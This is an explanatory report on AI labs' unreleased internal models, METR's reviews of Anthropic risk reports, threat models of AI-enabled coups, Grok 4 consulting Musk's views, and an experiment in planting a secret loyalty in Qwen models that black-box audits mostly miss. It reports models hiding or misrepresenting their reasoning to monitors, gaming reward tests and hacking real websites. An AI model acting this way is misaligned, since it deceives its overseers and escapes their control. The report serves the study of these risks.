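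Press accounts disagree about why Anthropic is not releasing Model 2. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the decision to safety concerns. Anthropic's report gives no such reason and says only that the company has no current plans to release the model externally. The company told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them.

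That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic may also have had other motives. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up its competitors. The word "exploratory" describes why Anthropic trained the model but is a poor guide to its importance, since staff were relying on it for everyday work. They had a better tool for building AI than any customer could buy, including the organisations approved for Mythos 5.

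### What METR could read and the public could not

The August report rated the risk from misaligned models, including Model 2, as low. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", The Next Web reports, but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. Before publishing, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out, misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, in which a Claude model can search far more messages than a person could. But a Claude model is a strange choice to audit a report on whether Claude models are trustworthy, and the review began by acknowledging a conflict of interest.

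METR, an independent evaluation group, provided a more useful check. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the private version of the report, without wider access to the company. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

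The private version contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, even though METR and Anthropic agreed on the overall rating. That rating will be harder to defend as models improve, because it depends heavily on what they cannot yet do.

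METR published two more assessments on 5 November, this time with much greater access. They concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning, because models that can help build their successors may improve faster than people can make them safe.

Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, at which a year's progress takes just over six months.

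Both versions are consistent with a best estimate slightly under two. But "not yet" suggests that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when it had privately written that it might already have passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

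The public still cannot check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a description of how to double the speed of AI research would help anyone trying to do it, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

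Better public evidence need not reveal research methods. For example, Anthropic surveys its staff about how they use its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, recommends a bigger sample, more precise answer options and different framing. Anthropic could publish the results of an improved survey without explaining what the respondents were working on.

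Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review.

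METR's reviews have nevertheless embarrassed Anthropic, which did not redact the October one. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But the commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic could send the evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

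### OpenAI's internal models

OpenAI also has unreleased models. One helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

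Unlike Anthropic with Model 2, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for holding a model back. But a decision not to release a model leaves open whether employees may use it, and the reasons for the decision may apply to their use too. A model that has trouble staying within its authorised tasks could do more harm on the company's own servers than in a customer's chat window.

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about how much its researchers use AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of a set of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers had given the agents these tasks, which would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by type of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

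The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures do not show that AI could do 46% of all such work. The success rate would also have risen without better models if researchers learned between March and October which tasks suited the agents. If they instead began handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' improvement.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, which few university researchers could afford. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, so its staff would have a large advantage over outsiders even if everyone used the same models.

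Mills writes that unreleased models have also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

By November 2026, employees at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, so it is good evidence that the debate was happening but weak evidence of how many people held each view.

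They worried about controlling the models as well as about misuse. Models trained by trial and error learn to game the tests used to reward them, and the sources said that some of the newest ones hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for their human monitors. Keeping such a model inside the company stops criminals from renting it, but it still works alongside the people and systems that build its successors. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills.

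Keeping models internal permanently would also prevent outside users and researchers from finding their faults, and it would give a few companies abilities that nobody else had. A later section considers how this exclusive access might help someone seize power.

One compromise is to share what a model produces without giving people access to the model. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check the proof without using that version. This works well for mathematics, where people can verify a result without trusting its source, but less well for software or business advice. A client who receives a finished program from a hidden model may have no practical way to look for a deliberate weakness in it.

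### Starting oversight before release

METR and another research group, Apollo Research, had argued in 2025 that oversight should begin before a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that employees could misuse a model, that someone could steal it as soon as it exists, and that the model itself could cause harm while working inside the company. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR wanted developers to test models earlier and to be more open about the capabilities they expected their next models to have.

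Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, focuses on the use of AI in AI research. A company could use an internal model to build a better one, then use that model to build another. Progress could speed up without anyone outside the company noticing. Rules that apply only once a model is released would not cover this work if the company released none of the models. The paper proposes that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use each model and for what, and share some information with governments.

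Mythos Preview illustrates this argument well. Most of the harms Anthropic considered in its risk update could have happened during the six weeks before the announcement. Poisoned training data, for instance, would have been just as damaging if Anthropic had never released the model. Model 2 illustrates the argument even better, because a rule that begins at release would never apply to it.

The main counterargument is that companies find problems by using their models. Tests cover situations someone thought of in advance, but hundreds of engineers doing real work will run into others. Anthropic counts a pilot period of internal use among its evidence on whether a model is aligned. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of the August report, agrees that such a pilot is valuable if the company monitors it properly. If a regulator banned all internal use until testing was complete, developers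 would lose this evidence and might learn of a fault only after the public did.

Rare faults may appear only after many runs. A misconfiguration gave Claude models unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and they hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. A preliminary test of 1,000 runs under the same conditions would have had only a 2% chance of catching such an incident.

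But Anthropic didn't notice the hacking until a later review, which it began only after OpenAI's troubles. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be sure it would notice something worse. Heavy use reveals a problem only if somebody checks the records. The August report also describes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring, so internal use could not have revealed much about them.

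The two positions are compatible if internal use begins in stages. A developer could first test a new model in isolation, then let a small team use it with full monitoring and no access to training data, and only later allow everyone to use it for research. The August report covers a review process before internal deployment, and Anthropic could use that review to impose such stages.

In November, Amodei announced one step in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. The delay gives safety staff time to find problems before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor. But Anthropic used Mythos Preview for three times that long before announcing it, and two weeks will achieve little unless a bad result can extend the wait.

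Outside evaluators could use the same period. METR's pilot study of internal models at Anthropic and three other companies ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview eight days into that study, and the company announced the model publicly three weeks after the study ended.

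## AI-enabled coups: how exclusive access could concentrate power

A strong private model gives its owner a better research tool than anyone else has, and might also give them political power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that one person or a small group controlling very advanced AI could take over a country, even an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger. Some of the early developments they describe have since happened, but most of their argument remains conjecture.

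### The AI the argument assumes

The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to take power, such as designing weapons, hacking, planning strategy, persuading people and running a government. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such AI would be much more advanced than anything then available, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

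Such AI would also be plentiful. By one estimate that they cite, the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

copies at once, or between a million and ten billion, all working around the clock. The range is very wide, but even a million expert workers would far outnumber any AI company's staff.

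The hacking part of this premise is less hypothetical than it was in 2025. The 2026 forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Anthropic's Mythos reduces the number of people a plotter would need for "targeted disruption". A commenter on another copy of the post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, suggests that the most exposed countries have weak governments, poor civilian control of the army and a few critical computer systems.

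In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding and mathematics. Computers can automatically check answers in those two fields and use the results for training, but political plans don't provide such quick feedback.

### Why coups have needed people

A military coup can succeed with only a small part of the army. Davidson told AXRP that, according to the scholar Naunihal Singh, plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing victory. Soldiers who privately disagree stay quiet because they don't know how many others disagree. But the new rulers still need people to run the country. After one coup in Ghana, so much of society was dissatisfied that the soldiers eventually gave way to a more democratic government.

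Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this restraint in three ways. The most direct is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an autonomous weapon trained to follow every order would fire. A head of state could demand this obedience openly, arguing that the armed forces already answer to their commander-in-chief.

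Another way is to give AI a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Ordinary conspirators have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plot. A secretly loyal system could work inside a ministry or an army whose leaders believed it served the state. Researchers have built simple versions in experiments, which the next section describes.

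A leader with exclusive access could get strategic advice, weapons research or hacking from AI instead of from human experts, who might refuse or alert the press. Opponents would have nothing comparable. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, exclusive access could be dangerous even before governments and armies deploy AI widely.

On its own, exclusive access is the weakest of the three. Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could stage a coup with it alone. The leader would most obviously ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army and government. Otherwise, the leader would need AI to design and build powerful new weapons quickly in a few automated factories, which Davidson acknowledged depends on more "sci-fi-esque" claims.

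### How access could narrow

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to compete at the frontier. The cost of developing the best models was rising about 2.5-fold a year, governments might merge projects for security, and the first company to automate its research might leave the others behind. The remaining companies would probably keep their most dangerous capabilities private and release others late.

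The paper's footnotes contain some contrary evidence. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, so at constant prices, a rival could a year later match a $900 million training run for $300 million. More groups were also training very expensive models, up from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards.

Access could also narrow inside a company. Many employees can now use their employer's strongest models, including helpful-only versions. As models become more dangerous, a company might restrict them, and its chief executive might demand to be exempt from both the restrictions and monitoring, citing productivity. If AI then replaced the researchers, few other people would have a reason to use the models. The gap in access documented so far, as with Anthropic's Model 2, is between a company's staff and everyone else.

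Leaders also decide who gets computing power, so two people with the same model can have very unequal tools. The score of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80% when it could use more computing. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, argues that this inequality could become much larger. Early reasoning models stopped improving once they had used about as much computing on a task as they did on each task in training, but some newer ones keep improving well past that point. Companies might eventually find it worthwhile to use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing on an important task as on a training task. Outside testers could then have the right weights and still underestimate what the company could do with them.

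### How a private model could widen its owner's lead

A company that uses its private model to build a better one might increase its lead with each generation. Whether it does depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Suppose a company is ahead by *G₀* months, measured in progress at the pace of research without AI. If its research now runs at *a* times that pace and its rival's at *b* times, then after *t* months the lead is

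$$G = G_0 + (a - b)\,t$$

With an initial lead of three months, a year of research gives these results:

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead after a year, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 3 |
| 2× | 2× | 3 |
| 2× | 1.8× | 5.4 |
| 2× | 1× | 15 |

A private model widens its owner's lead only if it speeds up the owner's work more than rivals' tools speed up theirs. Anthropic privately estimated that AI had almost doubled the pace of its research, but that figure covers all its use of AI, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from models that others lacked. Rivals such as OpenAI also have private models.

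Fully automating AI research could greatly widen a developer's lead over its rivals. Davidson put a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after automation, which is nine times the ordinary pace. A rival that started four months behind and continued at the ordinary pace would be 4 + (9 − 1) × 4 = 36 months behind at the end of that period.

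Companies have already begun to withhold models from people who might use them to catch up. In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos to automate much of their work, while Fable 5's safeguards stopped outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes this as when a long-theorised practice "stopped being a theory". Anthropic initially hid the safeguards, and it kept them in place after it stopped hiding them.

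Anthropic said it wanted to keep America's advantage over foreign adversaries. Transformer mentions two other possible motives, profit and the hope that a big lead would make it easier to pause later for safety work. All three would lead to the same restriction, so Transformer argues that the more important question is who should be allowed to impose it.

### A company leader's path to power

Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company might plan a coup by combining exclusive access to AI models with models that are secretly loyal to them. Each step of the plan removes a group of people who could otherwise have stopped it.

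| Step | Who could have stopped it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its strongest model for internal use | Customers, outside researchers | Has happened |
| The leader gets access without the usual limits or monitoring | Security staff, the board | No confirmed case |
| AI takes over the research | Researchers | Partial: AI does much of the work, but people still direct it |
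| The leader has the AI make the next generation secretly loyal | Engineers who would have had to do it | Laboratory experiments only |
| Each generation passes on the loyalty and gets through outside tests | Auditors | Conjecture |
| The government and army adopt the company's systems | Officials who buy and inspect them | Partial: they use AI for classified work, but have not replaced their forces with it |
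| The systems help the leader take power | Soldiers, civil servants, courts | Conjecture |

In the report's fuller story, an official rather than a chief executive heads a merged government project in 2030. The official gradually replaces the researchers with obedient AI, gives later systems a secret loyalty that no outside group is advanced enough to detect, and finally uses the army's robots against the president.

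Six of the seven steps have not fully happened. If each had an independent 50% chance, the whole sequence would have a 1.6% chance; at 80% each, it would have a 26% chance. Neither figure is a forecast, because early success would probably make the later steps easier and there are other routes to a coup. But the large gap between them means that any estimate of the danger depends heavily on guesses about steps nobody has observed.

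Davidson calls a coup by a company more speculative than one by a head of state. American companies have backed coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, though autonomous weapons would reduce that need. Armies also buy from several suppliers, which would be less of an obstacle to a coup if a single AI company became dominant.

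A company leader would also have to keep the loyalty hidden, unlike a president who openly demanded obedience. Someone might invent a better test years later and reveal the loyalty by running it on a stored copy of the model. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and contractors and security staff would check them. Davidson thought it might be impossible to build a hidden loyalty into all these systems.

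### Advantages short of a coup

A company could exploit private models in lesser ways, some of which need no advance in AI.

Nobody has documented an AI company trading on an unreleased model's forecasts, so the practice is conjecture, but it would be hard to detect. If a company made 100 bets of $1 million at even odds and won 55, it would gain $10 million. Someone choosing bets by coin toss would win at least 55 about 18% of the time, so the record alone would be weak evidence of an advantage.

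Lobbying with a private model is also conjecture. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is exceptionally good at running campaigns and choosing allies. AI companies' leaders already have influence through political donations, which don't require a private model. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political fund supporting President Trump.

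There is better evidence that companies know more than they publish. Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up is one example. But there is no evidence that knowing more has won companies easier rules. Davidson and colleagues also expected a leading company to lobby for restrictions on its competitors. But when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models in July 2026, several AI leaders spoke against it, and Brockman indicated he did not support it.

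The clearest evidence concerns customers who are also competitors. Application developers paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025 (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). Model providers also sell applications. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to keep selling Claude to a company joining a rival.

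Windsurf lost access to models that other customers could still buy, so the case shows the power of a supplier more than that of a secret model. A private model adds to that power because its owner can build products with it before customers know it exists. Ramzanali and Wheeler want rules against unfair discrimination, like those that once required railways and telephone companies to serve their competitors.

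### Would rivals, staff or governments stop it?

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, rivalled the best American models in July 2026, and anyone could download it free. By 3 December, a later version was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap in hacking was wider, at six to seven months by Epoch AI's October estimate.

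These figures exclude unreleased models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and adding that time would make the lead about four and a half months overall and eight months in hacking, which is still far from a monopoly. The OECD likewise finds that companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, though it expects the concentration of chips, data and skills to become a bigger problem.

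The coup report answers that a lead of a few months could matter enormously once AI speeds up its own development. Rival models would also be of limited use against an army already equipped with loyal machines because, as Davidson pointed out to AXRP, citizens with equally good AI could not install it on the government's robots. This is a good reply for the future it describes, but at today's pace a few months' lead does not give anyone that kind of power.

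For now, staff are a strong check on secret loyalties in AI models. Davidson and colleagues accept that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without other staff noticing, because it took so much technical work. AI is starting to do more of that work. One Anthropic employee wrote that they had "barely written a line of code" since Fable 5's release. People still choose the projects and can object to them, but they may see less of what goes into the next model.

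On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson proposed making AI part of the check on power by training AI workers to follow the law and company rules, and to report suspicious activity to several powerful people. He suggested doing this before AI progress becomes too fast for humans to follow. The safeguard would work only if the leader could not secretly retrain the AI workers.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a different deterrent, arguing that a chief executive who succeeded in training a model to hide its loyalty would have reason to fear that it was also hiding goals of its own, and might lose everything by trusting it with a coup. Davidson answered that the company could have better tests than outsiders, and that a model trained to pass particular tests might still fail others. But he agreed that companies worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to deploy their models in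 the army quickly, as a coup would probably require.

AI companies also depend on chips, electricity and the law, so they could not easily defy the state. In June 2026, investors raised $35 billion to finance Anthropic's lease of chips from Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google is a competitor. That month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest released models within hours.

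That makes a coup by a company less likely, but the government itself could be the danger. Heads of state might demand exclusive access on national security grounds, and a war could give them an excuse to deploy AI with few safeguards. Governments may also know less about companies' models than their legal powers suggest. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the White House's August 2026 testing scheme encouraged companies to share models as late as possible before release. Once a company shared a model, its own staff could no longer use it, which gave the company another reason to wait.

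Doubts about the pace of AI progress affect the whole argument. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of experts whose median forecasts for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. Those forecasts look far too cautious after three more years of progress, but no published measurement shows the threefold or ninefold acceleration that would turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Davidson and colleagues argue for acting now because safeguards take time to build and because a leader who already had such power could block them.

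### Would it be safer to share the models?

If exclusive access is dangerous, the obvious alternative is wider access. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that democracy and open science both depend on wide participation, and that commercial incentives are concentrating AI without anyone planning it. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that even Amodei has expressed unease about how suddenly and accidentally this concentration has happened.

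Wider access creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. If each of 200 organisations had a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use its model, there would be about an 18% chance each year that at least one would do so. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong forum post that announced the report, feared hackers as much as company leaders, because a hacker could impersonate a trusted person or secretly alter a model's training.

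Davidson and colleagues propose making strategic advice widely available, giving hacking tools first to people protecting critical systems, and restricting military research, with several government bodies overseeing it. Their firmest rule is that no person or organisation should have sole access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partly follows this approach for hacking, but it does less to limit the company's advantage in AI research, because Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself.

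Measures against coups could also backfire. Another LessWrong commenter warned that leaders might use the threat as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Others asked whether preventing a human takeover might make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely, for example by prolonging a dangerous race. According to the replies, some measures could have this effect, but many, such as checking models for hidden goals, would reduce both dangers.

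The argument has gained influence since 2025. Forethought, where Davidson and Hadshar work, says that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme concentration of power second among the world's problems. Hadshar broadened the argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She argued that gradual changes, such as growing economic inequality and the public's declining ability to understand events, could be as dangerous as a deliberate coup. Among other remedies, she favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a president could not have it while the legislature and courts lacked it.

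## Grok 4 and the experiments on hidden loyalty

In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Nobody has shown that xAI intended this, and anyone who opened the model's reasoning could see the searches. A loyalty that someone deliberately built in and hid would be harder to find. In 2026, researchers gave small models a simple hidden loyalty, and most of their outside tests missed it.

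### How Grok 4 consulted its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Soon afterwards, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of the 64 citations it gave referred to Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits Howard with documenting the behaviour first, although Willison (2025), in *Grok*, follows the trail back to an X user called micah_erfan.

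Willison bought a subscription and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked which side of the conflict Grok supported and told it to answer in one word. Grok wrote in its reasoning that it had no personal opinions, and that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched the web for that stance and X for Musk's posts about the conflict, and answered "Israel".

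How often this happened is unclear. Willison knew of two other examples, but he also knew of a user for whom Grok 4 looked up its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press story in The Journal, says only that the model did it "sometimes". People are more likely to share a search for Musk's opinions than an ordinary answer, so the known examples cannot give a reliable rate.

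The subject and wording of a question both affected whether Grok 4 consulted Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the model ran similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but did not mention Musk when a user asked about the best type of mango. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model ran five searches and produced a table comparing both sides' arguments.

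On 15 July, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's earlier guess. According to the company, when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions. But it could also identify itself as xAI's model, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order to "align itself with the company". xAI added a system prompt instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

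### The prompt change of May 2025

Two months earlier, somebody had changed Grok's political answers directly. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in the early hours of 14 May an unauthorised edit to the system prompt led the Grok bot on X to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa, even in conversations about other subjects. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies.

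Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. xAI did not reveal who made the edit or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The February change is closer to loyalty than the May one, because it protected the owner's reputation.

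xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review each change.

The published record soon turned out to be incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed a prompt that told the model not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that text in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended automating the process. xAI's GitHub page has continued to list its collection of prompts, but in April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products, apparently not counting xAI's collection.

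Even a complete record would not have explained the searches for Musk's views. Grok 4 returned its system prompt when Willison asked for it. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides.

### Later episodes

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, to test how much the prompt changes had affected its politics. By 11 July 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and answers to about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI had made some of the changes after Musk complained in public about Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, a version for business customers, without those prompts, gave more neutral answers. A company testing the business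 version would therefore have learned little about the politics of the Grok that people used on X.

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it called him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk said users had manipulated the model, but The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* found that many of their questions were open-ended. xAI then limited Grok's use of older posts by Musk and the company, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*. If those posts were the cause, July's instruction to ignore Musk's beliefs had not fully removed his influence on Grok's answers.

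Users could also turn Grok against Musk. In August 2026 it falsely accused him and called for an assassination, then blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", meaning that outside text had overridden its instructions (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, 2026). That explanation came from Grok itself, and chatbots are unreliable at explaining their own workings. But a model built to serve Musk reliably should not have done this.

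A political lean is weaker evidence of loyalty than any of these episodes. In October 2026, the research group Convovo told Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to search the web and name a candidate in each of 479 American races, three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (Lin, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News, reports that when the models picked a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. These percentages leave out refusals, which made up more than a fifth of each model's answers.

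OpenAI's model had the stronger lean, but a lean alone is no reason to think a model serves a particular person. Better evidence would be a lean that followed someone's interests, for example if Grok switched sides whenever Musk did. Convovo's results also depended heavily on the set-up. With search turned off and the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Both companies' chat apps refused the original question.

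### Why Grok's behaviour does not prove intent

Grok 4 gave special weight to the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, on questions in which he had a political interest, and xAI had not told users that it would. This favoured Musk whatever the cause, but the public evidence fits an accident better than a plan. The system prompt called for balance, users could see the searches, and a small change in the question could produce a very different answer. Someone who wanted Grok to spread Musk's views secretly could have trained it to express them without searching.

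xAI may still have intended Grok to agree with Musk, because training can create a preference that no prompt mentions, and outsiders have not seen Grok's training records. A record showing that xAI rewarded answers for agreeing with Musk would prove intent. Complete records showing no such rewards would be good evidence for xAI's account. By contrast, xAI accepts that somebody made the February and May changes deliberately, but it is still unknown on whose behalf.

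### A loyalty built on purpose

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, avoided the problem of intent by creating a loyalty themselves. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model favoured one real politician, whom they call A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged harmful action. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

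They call this a narrow secret loyalty, an objective that favours a particular person or organisation (the principal) and takes effect only under a private condition. Write *M* for the fine-tuned model, *M₀* for the original and *c* for the condition. The definition then requires that

$$P_M(\text{favours } A \mid c) > P_{M_0}(\text{favours } A \mid c)$$

$$P_M(\text{favours } A \mid \text{not } c) \approx P_{M_0}(\text{favours } A \mid \text{not } c)$$

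The loyalty must also exist before deployment, stay hidden and cause harm when it takes effect. It is broader than a standard backdoor, which links a fixed trigger, such as a particular phrase, to a fixed response, but narrower than a general loyalty, where the model would look for chances to help its principal in any situation.

At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the conversations. Its scores matched human labels in 45 of 50 conversations, and its five errors were all false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

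### What the auditors tried

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty through black-box methods, which use only what a model writes, not its internal workings. The simplest method was to ask the model whom it secretly served, when and how. In two others, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, or of its supposedly private notes, and let the model continue. In a fourth, the auditor removed the chat format, in case the loyalty was easier to elicit without the assistant persona. In the last, the model questioned itself by writing both sides of a conversation.

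Each method used ten prompts, and the model answered each one three times. The researchers repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing exactly what to look for. The table gives the range across the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Found by direct questioning | Found by all five methods, on average |
|---|---|---|
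| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 10–17% | 3–6% |
| Both | 7–33% | 5–17% |

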